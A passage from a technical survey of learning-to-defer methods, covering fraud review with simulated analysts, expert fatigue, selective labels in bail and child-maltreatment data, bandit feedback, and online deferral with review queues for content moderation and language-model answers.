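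Alves and colleagues used CP-SAT, a general solver from Google, and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. A specialised method would find the exact optimum quickly, because every case takes up one unit of an expert's capacity. Wu and colleagues use a network flow algorithm to solve the same kind of problem when they assign cases in batches. The knapsack difficulty that Charusaie and Samadi describe arises only when cases take up different amounts of capacity.

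In the main fraud review setting, the penalty is 1 for accepting a fraudulent application and 0.057 for rejecting a legitimate one, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17 or 18 wrongly rejected customers. Alves and colleagues multiply each training case's loss by the penalty for getting that case wrong. If an application has a 10% chance of fraud, the weighted probability becomes $0.10/(0.10+0.057\times0.90)=0.66$, and the classifier rejects it.

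This weighting leads to the right choice for each case on its own, but not necessarily when cases compete for an analyst's time. For example, one alert might have a 50% chance of fraud and another a 2% chance, with average costs at stake of 0.53 and 0.08. If the analyst's weighted advantage is 0.10 on the first and 0.20 on the second, the solver gives the analyst the second and saves 0.015, although the first would have saved 0.053. To minimise the total cost, the solver would have to multiply each probability by the cost at stake.

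### The fraud data and the simulated analysts

The data set contains one million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. A separate alert model flags suspicious applications, and only these go to the classifier or an analyst. Alves and colleagues set it to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. At the 5% setting, it flagged 52% of the frauds, so the other 48% never reached the deferral system.

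For each of six scenarios, they simulated nine analysts. An analyst wrongly rejects a legitimate application with probability $\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha s(x))$ and misses a fraud with probability $\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha s(x))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s(x)$ is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score. The weights differ between analysts. Because their errors depend on many features at once, these analysts are more realistic than an expert who knows some classes perfectly and guesses on the rest. Their average costs were spread around the classifier's.

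In the basic test, the classifier and each of the nine analysts received a tenth of the alerts. Other versions varied these shares, for 25 runs per scenario. The comparison method was the one-vs-all loss for several experts, which sends each case to the highest-scoring expert who still has a place. The average costs per 100 alerts were:

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
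|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six scenarios, and its lead over one-vs-all was statistically significant in five. In the first scenario, it did no better than random assignment. When wrong rejections had the lowest cost, the estimates of the analysts' accuracy were worse than chance, so any gain there had to come from choosing the right cases for the classifier.

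Alves and colleagues credit the improvement to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF also assigns whole batches at once, while one-vs-all handles cases one at a time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The test is also weak evidence about scarce expert time, because the analysts had to take about 90% of the alerts. A bank with few analysts would give the classifier a much larger share.

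They also warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and may look bad in a performance review. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time, which would also provide fresh data for retraining.

### Experts who tire

A hard limit treats an expert as equally accurate from the first case of the day to the last. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let accuracy depend on the number of cases $n$ that the expert has already taken:

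$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(n/n_1)^2 & \text{if } n\leq n_1,\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & \text{if } n>n_1.\end{cases}$$

The expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up that lasts until case $n_1$, then falls, fastest around case $n_2$. In one example, scaled to a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 cases and to about 70% after 120.

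Each deferral now makes the expert less accurate on later cases. The system may do better to answer a moderately difficult case itself and save the expert for a harder one, so the best decision depends on both the current case and the workload so far. Zhang and colleagues train the system, called FALCON, by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each correct decision over a whole session. Two multipliers keep the number of deferrals within a lower and an upper limit. The multiplier for the upper limit acts as a learned penalty on deferring, which rises while the system defers too often and falls when it defers less. For example, with limits of 55% and 65% on deferrals, the system answers about 40% of cases itself.

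The shape of the fatigue curve comes from psychological research, which has found that people warm up at first and lose vigilance during long, repetitive tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew the numbers for the curve at random from ranges they chose for each data set, not from measurements of the experts in question. For CIFAR-100, the simulated expert started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and declined towards 40% to 50%. Simulated experts did not recover during a session but recovered fully before the next one.

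On four image collections, including images of tissue samples and mouse bones, FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier deferral methods at every level of coverage. It also did best when the simulated expert stayed above 80% accuracy. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test, because the earlier methods had no information about workload.

The simulated experts are also equally likely to err on every image at a given workload, so the system never has to learn which cases suit them. During testing, FALCON receives the images and the number of cases the expert has taken, but not whether the expert's answers were correct. It therefore cannot distinguish an expert who tires quickly from one who tires slowly, and has to use a policy that works reasonably well for both.

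## 2017 to 2026: learning when outcomes are seen only for some decisions

Most of the methods so far need the true label of every training case, but that label can be missing for two reasons. Sometimes the decision prevents the outcome from occurring. If a judge refuses a defendant bail, nobody will ever know whether the defendant would have reoffended while on bail. In other cases the true label exists, but people learn it only if someone reviews the case. For example, a post that a moderation model leaves up may be abusive even if no moderator ever sees it. The two problems need different remedies because a later review can recover the missing label only in the second.

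### Defendants who stay in jail

Data have selective labels when they record the true outcome only for cases that received a certain decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied this with bail, where only the records of defendants whom a judge released show whether they returned to court.

The missing outcomes limit what a system can learn about the expert as well as the model. If the expert is a judge, every labelled case is one in which the judge released the defendant. In those cases the judge always predicted that the defendant would return, just as a model that predicts this for everyone would. The system therefore can't learn from the labels whether the judge jails the right people.

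The labels that do exist can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in the records, but the judge notices in court that half of them have strong family support. If released, 10% of the defendants with support would fail to return, against 50% of the others. The judge releases the 500 with support and jails the rest. The recorded failure rate is then 10%, so an algorithm trained on the records would release all 1,000 and predict 100 failures, when there would actually be 300.

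### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid guessing at missing outcomes by using differences in leniency between judges. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to return. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 144 fail to return. To test an algorithm, one has it jail the 200 it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 80 of those 200 had failed to return, 64 failures remain among the other 700, compared with 84 among the strict judge's 700.

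Both procedures now release 70% of their defendants, and random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The failure rate, as a share of all defendants, is 6.4% with the algorithm and 8.4% with the strict judge. The comparison uses only observed outcomes. The method is called contraction because it shrinks the set of released defendants.

Contraction can only remove people from that set. The 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. The result therefore measures the lenient judge and the algorithm working in sequence. It approximates the algorithm's own performance only if the algorithm would have jailed mostly the same 100 people. The method also cannot test release rates above 90%, and it is imprecise if the lenient judge has decided few cases. If assignment is not random, for example because the lenient judge handles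 minor offences, the algorithm can seem to perform well only because the defendants it was tested on were less likely to fail.

In 2018, Kleinberg and the same colleagues published a larger study of bail decisions, which also relied on nearly random assignment to judges. In one simulation, ranking defendants by an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. However, keeping the jailing rate constant means releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the simulation requires estimates of how those people would have behaved, which contraction cannot provide. The study also compares the algorithm with the judges as a whole and does not identify the defendants for whom a judge would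 decide better.

### Comparing two systems in use

A randomised trial can compare two working systems even though neither reveals what jailed defendants would have done. Let $J$ be the share of defendants that a system jails, $F$ the share that it releases and that then fail to return, and $q$ the unknown share who would fail if everyone were released. A share $q-F$ of defendants are then in jail and would have failed, so $J-(q-F)$ are in jail unnecessarily. Adding the wrong releases gives a total error rate of

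$$J+2F-q.$$

Random assignment makes $q$ the same for both systems, apart from chance, so it cancels when their error rates are compared. If one system jails 30% and has 8% failures, its error rate is $46\%-q$. A second system that jails 25% and has 9% failures has an error rate of $43\%-q$, which is 3 points lower. The comparison is valid only if the system affects defendants' behaviour solely through the decision to release or jail them.

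*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, distinguishes such live systems from those that exist only offline. The data generally yield only a range of possible error rates for an offline system, because it might release people whom every live system jailed.

### Cases on which experts agree

The standard correction for a selected sample is inverse-probability weighting, which DeSalvo and colleagues also use to correct for expert answers they did not collect. If judges release a quarter of the defendants with certain features, each of these released defendants counts four times. The correction assumes ignorability, which means that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. It also assumes positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of release.

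In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that positivity rarely holds with selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting cannot correct for this if the data contain no released defendants of that kind.

Their remedy is to treat agreement between experts as evidence of the outcome. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. Where the predicted probability of a decision that reveals the outcome is below a small threshold $\epsilon$, they use the experts' prediction of the outcome as the true label. They can still use inverse-probability weights for the remaining cases.

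They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each referral. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days. With $\epsilon=0.05$, filling in labels made almost no difference to overall performance, because workers rarely agreed strongly that a call needed no investigation.

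De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and filling in the labels corrected this. Testing on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. The experiment shows how much the method can help when consistent experts are right, but it cannot test whether they are right, because the researchers built that assumption into the data. If all call workers wrongly dismiss some kind of report, the method records their mistake as the truth and the model learns to repeat it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave such shared biases to future work.

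An organisation can also restore positivity by sometimes accepting cases it would normally reject. Wei (2020) studied this in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, for applicants with no features to tell them apart. Suppose a lender earns 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it needs a repayment rate of 80% to break even. If its estimate is based on four loans, three of them repaid, the estimated rate is 75% and the next loan loses 0.05 on average. But there is a 60% chance that the next two loans will both be repaid, which would raise the estimate to 83% and make lending profitable, so a patient lender should continue.

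Wei proved that if future profits count for less than present ones, the best policy starts leniently, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates and may eventually stop lending to a group for good. The lender then learns nothing more about the group, even if it was profitable. If only the long-run average matters, the lender should always keep some chance of accepting applicants. Banks can pay for such experiments, but they are hardly an option for courts, which would have to release some defendants at random, including murder suspects.

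### Learning from logged rewards

Many decisions, such as which treatment to give or what price to offer, have no single correct label. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) train a deferral system for these decisions from logs of past cases. Each log entry contains the features $x_i$, the action $a_i$ that a person took and the resulting reward $v_i$. The reward of any other action is unknown.

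Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that people chose action $a$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability under the new algorithm, and $\rho(x)$ the probability of deferring. If a human decision costs $C$, the objective to maximise is

$$\sum_i\left[\rho(x_i)\,(v_i-C)+(1-\rho(x_i))\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,v_i\right].$$

The human part needs no correction, because the logged rewards came from people's own decisions. The algorithm's part uses inverse-probability weights. Suppose doctors gave patients of some type treatment A 80% of the time, with an average reward of 0.5, and treatment B the other 20%, with an average of 0.7. To evaluate an algorithm that always chooses B, we give each B case a weight of $1/0.2=5$ and each A case a weight of 0. The algorithm's estimated average reward is $0.2\times5\times0.7=0.70$, compared with 0.54 for the doctors.

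Gao and colleagues can train the algorithm first and the router afterwards, or both together. For their tests, they converted fully labelled data into logs by revealing only whether the label a person had picked was right. On a data set of images labelled by 18 crowdworkers, with 0.3 deducted for each human decision, the average total reward was 53.8 for people alone and 66.5 for the algorithm alone. The combined system averaged 77.1 with separate training and 79.2 with joint training. With a larger network, joint training's lead over the algorithm alone narrowed from 12.7 to 8.7.

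On a text data set with five crowdworkers and no charge for their time, joint training earned 250.3, the same as randomly chosen workers without any algorithm. A version that also chose which worker to ask earned 270.4 and never used the least accurate worker. But the best worker was right 93% of the time, and asking that worker about every text would have earned roughly 278, so this isn't strong evidence for combining people with an algorithm.

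The weights become unreliable for actions that people rarely took. An action chosen in 1% of cases gets a weight of 100, so a few lucky results can make it look excellent. Gao and colleagues cap the weights at 10, which makes the estimates more stable but biases them for rare actions. If people never took an action, the logs contain no evidence about its results. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) therefore treat experts' consistency as evidence that the usual action is right, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues do. They also send people any case that looks unlike the training data, reasoning that people may adapt better to new situations.

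### When experts know more than the records

Ignorability fails if experts act on information missing from the records, and such information is also one of the main reasons to defer to them. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) shows the problem with a small example, adapted here to patients. All patients look the same in the data, but half get a benefit of 2 if treated and nothing if untreated, while the other half get a benefit of 1 if untreated and nothing if treated. The doctor can partly tell the two groups apart and makes the better choice 80% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.2.

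Because the doctor chose well whom to treat, 80% of the treated patients gained 2, and the average benefit among all treated patients was 1.6. An algorithm that assumes ignorability would expect the same average benefit from treating everyone, so it would stop deferring to the doctor. The true average from treating everyone is 1.0, so the patients would be worse off.

Gao and Yin limit how far hidden information can shift the expert's choices. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability of an action as estimated from the records and $p$ the true probability given everything that matters. They assume that

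$$\frac1\Gamma\;\leq\;\frac{p/(1-p)}{\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)}\;\leq\;\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden influence. In the example, half of the patients received treatment, so $\tilde p=0.5$. With $\Gamma=4$, the true probability can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the inverse-probability weight from 1.25 to 5. The system evaluates the algorithm with the least favourable weights, 1.25 for patients who gained 2 and 5 for those who gained nothing:

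$$\frac{0.8\times1.25\times2+0.2\times5\times0}{0.8\times1.25+0.2\times5}=1.0.$$

This is below the doctor's 1.2, so the system correctly defers. As long as the doctor keeps deciding the same way, the doctor's average can be taken straight from the records without such an adjustment.

The decisions depend heavily on $\Gamma$, which researchers must choose from domain knowledge or estimate from other evidence. With $\Gamma=2$, the worst case in the example is 1.33, and the system would wrongly treat everyone. With a very large $\Gamma$, almost any algorithm has a poor worst case, so the system sends the expert cases that the algorithm would decide better. Gao and Yin also allow a separate $\Gamma$ for each expert, since some may have more private information than others.

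*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) addresses the same difficulty for predictive algorithms in general. If judges release 70% of defendants and 10% of those fail to return, the failure rate with everyone released could be anywhere between 7% and 37%, because the data don't show what the other 30% would have done. Any narrower range requires an assumption about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

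### The labels a working system produces

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that learning to defer assumes data that working systems don't produce. Their example is fraud detection in online shopping. When a purchase is declined, no one finds out whether it was fraudulent, so its label is missing. Analysts review only a small fraction of purchases, perhaps 5%, those on which the model is least confident. The rest have no human prediction.

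Methods that fill in missing expert predictions don't easily solve this problem, because they learn from the difficult purchases and must extrapolate to the easy ones. Leitão and colleagues point out that a deferral system therefore can't simply retrain on data from its own operation, even though changing fraud patterns make retraining necessary. They credit Gao and colleagues with replacing labels with rewards, which are known even for declined purchases because these earn zero whether or not they were fraudulent. But that method still needs a human decision for every training case. Two years later, Alves and colleagues still trained their fraud review method on complete labels, which their artificial data could provide.

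### Reviewing some of the cases the model keeps

When the truth exists but only a review reveals it, the organisation can choose which cases to review, and this makes the problem much easier. Suppose a model handles 1,000 posts. It keeps 800 and gets 90% of them right. It defers the other 200, on which it would have been right 60% of the time. If reviewers establish the truth only for deferred posts, the model appears to be 60% accurate. Its actual accuracy on all 1,000 posts is

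$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.60=0.84.$$

The bias can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the expert is right on 85% of posts of either kind. The current system is then right on 89% of posts. A manager who assumed the model was right on 60% of all posts would send every post to the expert and lower accuracy to 85%.

To correct the estimate, the organisation reviews a random 5% of the kept posts as well. That is 40 posts, of which the model should get about 36 right. Simply pooling all 240 reviewed posts gives $(120+36)/240=65\%$, which is still far too low. Each kept post in the sample had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so it should count 20 times, while each deferred post counts once:

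$$\frac{1\times120+20\times36}{1000}=0.84.$$

This is the same inverse-probability weighting as before, but the organisation sets the probabilities itself. Positivity holds because every kept post has a chance of being sampled. Ignorability holds because the sample is drawn at random, so nobody has to guess what a judge or doctor knew.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise in a single batch. With 40 random reviews, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. After 20 batches, or 800 random reviews, it falls to less than 2 points. The random reviews take a sixth of the reviewers' time, which they could otherwise spend on posts where they have a larger advantage over the model.

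If the sample isn't random, the weights make the estimate worse. Suppose staff review 40 kept posts that users complained about, and the model was wrong on half of them. Counting each of these posts 20 times gives an accuracy of 52%, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected 60%.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers being right. If there are two possible labels and reviewers err on a random 5% of posts, the estimated accuracy is 80.6% instead of 84%. The answer from the expert who handled a deferred case can't serve as the truth, as with the single radiologist's reading of an X-ray, so estimating the expert's accuracy requires a second reviewer or later evidence.

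A random sample can miss rare mistakes, just as a random set of readings could miss the X-rays with implants. If ten of the model's 80 errors on kept posts come from one unusual kind of post, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of catching any of them. The same problem arises with confident errors in AI training data. An organisation can sample suspicious kinds of post more heavily if it adjusts the weights and gives every post some chance of review. Online algorithms for one-sided feedback make these sampling choices as cases arrive.

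## 2024 to 2026: deferring online to experts with a queue

In a system that learns while it handles real cases, the experts' normal work can supply the labels that came from extra reviews in the previous section. Suppose an AI tool answers patients' questions and defers some of them to a doctor. A deferral protects the patient from a wrong answer and shows whether the tool's own answer was right, which helps the tool handle similar questions later. But the doctor can take only so many questions an hour, so each deferral also makes other patients wait. The tool has to defer often enough to keep learning where it fails, without filling the queue with questions it could have answered.

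Researchers judge such systems by their regret, the extra cost compared with a benchmark policy over $T$ cases:

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{cost}_t\ \text{of the system}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{cost}_t\ \text{of the benchmark}\Big].$$

If each error counts as a loss of 1 and the system makes 1,300 errors where the benchmark makes 1,000, its regret is 300. The benchmark is usually the best policy that could be chosen given the model's accuracy on each type of case, but without the answer to any particular case. If regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of cases, a hundred times as many cases produce only ten times the regret, so the average regret per case falls to a tenth.

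### When every decision reveals its result

A company can see how an investment turned out whether a person or a model chose it. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) study deferral with this kind of feedback in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*. They treat it as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an action based on the features of the case and sees the result. Consulting the person uses up part of a fixed total budget $B$. The person can be wrong, so the system has to learn how well both the person and the model perform.

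The system explores by choosing whichever option has the highest plausible accuracy. Suppose the model was right on 80% of a few cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 92%. The person has decided many cases, and their accuracy is almost certainly no higher than 88%. Ignoring any penalty for consultation, the system picks the model. If the model is worse than the person, its results soon lower the 92% and the system switches to the person. The system also subtracts a penalty for each consultation, which rises when the budget is being used too quickly, much like the virtual queues described earlier.

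When the budget is a fixed share of the number of cases, regret grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring constants, the proof requires a budget above $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, which is about 15,000 for 20 features and 50,000 cases. Reid and colleagues used a budget of 8,000 in a simulation of that size, and regret still grew more slowly than the number of cases. In another simulation, where the person was strong exactly where the model was weak, the algorithm did not clearly beat a threshold on the model's expected performance, as the earlier results on confidence thresholds would suggest.

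*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* assumes similar feedback, but experts can join or leave between cases and their accuracy can drift. The system sometimes ignores its scores and picks a random class or available expert, with a probability that falls from 10% at the 1,000th case to 1% at the millionth. Regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ if a single linear scoring rule minimises the surrogate loss on every case.

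The paper also proves a faster rate of $\sqrt T$ if one option has almost all of the total score on every case. An expert can never have more than half of the total, because the class scores are probabilities that sum to 1 and an expert's score is one minus the expected cost of deferring to them. With 10,000 cases, the condition requires one option to have 99% of the total, so one class must be almost certain and the scores of all available experts must sum to about 0.01 or less. The faster rate therefore applies only when the experts are almost always wrong or very expensive, and deferral is then hardly ever worthwhile.

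The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three simulated experts came and went, and the categories they knew changed over time. The system mostly chose experts for articles they could classify, and its accuracy rose. The experts answered immediately, so there was no queue.

### Moderators and a review queue

Often nobody checks the answers that a system accepts from a model, so the system gets feedback only when it defers. In the example above, an optimistic system would pick the model because it might be 92% accurate, get no feedback and keep picking it. To learn anything, the system has to treat a model it has little data on as less accurate than it seems.

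Lykouris and Weng (2024) combine one-sided feedback with a queue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite 2023 figures from Facebook, which had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, the system classifies each new post, keeping or removing it for now, and decides whether to admit it to the review queue. Later, it schedules reviews by choosing which waiting post goes next. The classification stands until a reviewer reverses it, so a mistake does harm for as long as the post waits.

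Let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period from a post of type $k$ that nobody reviews, given the better choice between keeping and removing it. The post attracts views for $\ell_k$ periods, so a prompt review saves about $r_k\ell_k$. If $Q_k$ posts of the same type are already waiting, the system admits the new post when

$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\;\geq\;Q_k,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}}},$$

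where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ the longest lifetime. Suppose there are two types, texts and videos, which both last 200 periods, so $\beta$ is 0.05. Texts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a wrong decision costs 1 per period, so $r_k$ is 0.5. The left-hand side is then 5, and the system admits a text if no more than five others are waiting. If 95% of videos are harmful, $r_k$ is 0.05 and the system admits a video only when no other video is waiting. For scheduling, the system picks the type with the longest queue, giving more weight to types that reviewers can handle quickly.

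The benchmark has the same reviewers, but its admitted posts never wait, as long as the reviewers could handle all the posts admitted within a window of $w$ periods. Suppose one post arrives each period and reviewers need two periods per post on average, so the benchmark reviews half of the posts. A system that sends nothing to review has an average regret of at least $r\ell/2$ per period. If it sends everything, the queue grows until reviews come too late to matter, and the average regret is at least $r\ell/6$. Both bounds are proportional to the posts' lifetime $\ell$. Under the admission rule above, average regret is at most proportional to $w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+K$, so quadrupling the lifetime only about doubles this bound.

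Lykouris and Weng also describe a setting in which every deterministic policy has an average regret of at least $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}/6$, even if the harm of each type is known. This part of the regret comes from waiting, which the benchmark avoids, so learning cannot remove it.

When the system has to learn how harmful each type is, being optimistic about the value of a review is not enough. In one example, texts are again equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos last only 1/96 as long. The queue of texts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the system estimates the average harm of a video at zero and keeps every video. The remedy is a second queue with room for one post, which reviewers always serve first. A post can enter it if the system can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average.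 Learning then adds a regret of roughly $K\ell_{\max}/\sqrt T$ per period, which shrinks over time.

### A cutoff that falls as the queue grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a large language model backed by human experts. The language model is fixed, and the system learns only when to trust it. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, and the system takes its answer from the largest group of answers that agree. The size of this group, from 0 (no usable answer) to 20, is the confidence level, so there are 21 levels. The model's accuracy $h_j$ at level $j$ is unknown at first.

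Deferred questions join a queue. The system pays a fee for each deferral, a small cost per round for each waiting question, and a cost $c$ for each wrong answer it returns. Accepting an answer at level $j$ therefore has an expected cost of $c(1-h_j)$. The marginal cost of deferral, $M$, is the fee plus the expected rise in all later costs from adding one more question to the queue. The best policy defers when $c(1-h_j)>M$, or equivalently when

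$$h_j\;<\;1-\frac Mc.$$

With $c=10$ and a short queue that makes $M$ equal to 2, the cutoff is 0.8. If a backlog raises $M$ to 5, the cutoff falls to 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 3, so the system defers it when the queue is short and accepts it when the queue is long.

The system calculates $M$ backwards from the last round. Suppose the experts finish at most one question per round, with probability $\mu$. In the last round, with $b$ questions waiting, a fee $f$ and a waiting cost $g$ per round,

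$$M=f+\frac{g\,(b+1-\mu)}{\mu}.$$

Saketos and colleagues use $c=1$, $f=0.25$, $g=0.03$ and $\mu=0.35$ in their experiments. With these values, the cutoff in the last round is 69% when the queue is empty and 9% when seven questions are waiting.

### Estimates that stop their own labels

The obvious estimate of $h_j$, the share of reviewed answers at that level that were right, can stay too high forever. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% and the cutoff is 0.8, so the system should defer. If the first reviewed answer is right, which happens 60% of the time, the estimate becomes 100%. The cutoff is always below 100% because deferral has a fee, so the system now accepts every answer at this level. Once the experts have dealt with any such questions still in the queue, no more labels arrive to correct the estimate. With $c=10$ and $M=2$, each accepted answer has an expected cost of 4 instead of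 2, so regret grows in proportion to the number of such questions. If the first reviewed answer is wrong, the estimate becomes 0%, but the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct the underestimate.

The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, uses a lower confidence bound instead of the average. If a share $\hat h$ of $n$ reviewed answers was right, the bound is the lowest value $q\leq\hat h$ for which

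$$n\left(\hat h\log\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\log\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right)\;\leq\;\log T+\log\log T.$$

Before any reviews, the bound is zero. With $T=100{,}000$, it is 34% if 18 of 20 answers were right and 75% if 180 of 200 were right. At a cutoff of 69%, the system would still defer after 20 reviews but accept answers after 200. Only completed reviews count towards $n$, so a long queue also slows learning.

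The system uses the same low estimates to calculate $M$. If it underestimates the model at every level, it predicts that it will need the experts more often later, which can raise $M$ and lead it to accept answers it should defer. Saketos and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in their proof.

### Regret bounds and tests on three data sets

They measured regret against a policy that is given every $h_j$ but has the same queue, so regret includes only the loss from having to learn these values. If every accuracy either equals each cutoff or differs from it by at least $\gamma$, regret is at most proportional to $K\log T/\gamma$. Without this condition, regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do much better in general.

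The worst-case guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With the costs used in the experiments, a queue limit of eight questions, and 21 equally common levels, the full formula bounds regret at about 23,000 over 100,000 questions. That is 0.23 per question, almost as much as the fee for deferring a question.

The experiments used the small language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on three data sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). One question arrived in each round, so the experts could handle at most 35% of the questions. On the two mathematics sets, answers were more often right when more of the 20 attempts agreed on them. On MedMCQA, accuracy hardly varied with agreement until all 20 attempts agreed, and even then the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

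These differences determined how much learning could help. On the mathematics sets, a rule that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On MedMCQA, the same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and data set, and its regret was as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. The missing labels described above hurt the performance of a version that used plain averages.

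Methods that ignored the queue generally had much higher regret when experts could fall behind, but did about as well as KL-PBD when experts finished every question before the next one arrived. All the policies compared, including the benchmark, use only the confidence level. Low regret on MedMCQA doesn't mean that the system finds most wrong answers, because the confidence level is too weak a signal for the benchmark to identify them either.

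### When the experts make mistakes

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see exactly how harmful a post is. If experts are right only with probability $e$, the earlier rule for deferral with a charge gives a cutoff of $e-M/c$. With $c=10$, $M=2$ and $e=0.9$, the correct cutoff is 0.7, but assuming perfect experts gives 0.8.

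The experts' mistakes also distort the labels, as reviewers' mistakes did in the previous section, and here they change what the system defers. Suppose the language model is right on 85% of answers at some level. If the model and the expert err independently and never give the same wrong answer, the system would estimate the model's accuracy at $0.85\times0.9=76.5\%$, which is below 0.8, and defer. Each deferral has an expected cost of 3, including 1 for the expert's errors, compared with 1.5 for accepting the answer. More reviews narrow the uncertainty around this estimate but do not correct it. If the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the system can instead overestimate the model's accuracy.

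Reid and colleagues avoid this problem because their system learns the person's accuracy from actual results. With one-sided feedback, however, the expert's answer may be the only evidence, and having a second expert check it would add work to the same queue. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) instead has the system learn to correct expert answers.

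## 2022 to 2026: tests with people and the assumption of a fixed expert

Most of the experiments so far used simulated experts, or answers that people had given before any deferral system existed. Both kinds of experiment assume a fixed expert, who would give the same answer $m$ whether a case arrived in the normal course of work or because a model had passed it on. The system loss also assumes that the expert's answer is final on every deferred case. Studies with people cast doubt on the first assumption, and several recent methods drop the second.

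### Mammograms and chest X-rays

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested deferral on large sets of clinical data. Its system, CoDoC, works with a fixed diagnostic model and uses only the model's confidence score $s$. The model reports disease when $s$ is above a threshold. CoDoC uses past cases, each with a score, a clinical decision and a confirmed diagnosis, to learn the ranges of $s$ in which to defer.

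It aims to maximise $\lambda$ times the sensitivity (the share of ill people the system flags) plus $1-\lambda$ times the specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Above the threshold, a clinician can change the result only by clearing the patient. Deferring at score $s$ therefore pays when

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(s,\text{ clinician clears}\mid\text{healthy})\;>\;\lambda\,P(s,\text{ clinician clears}\mid\text{ill}).$$

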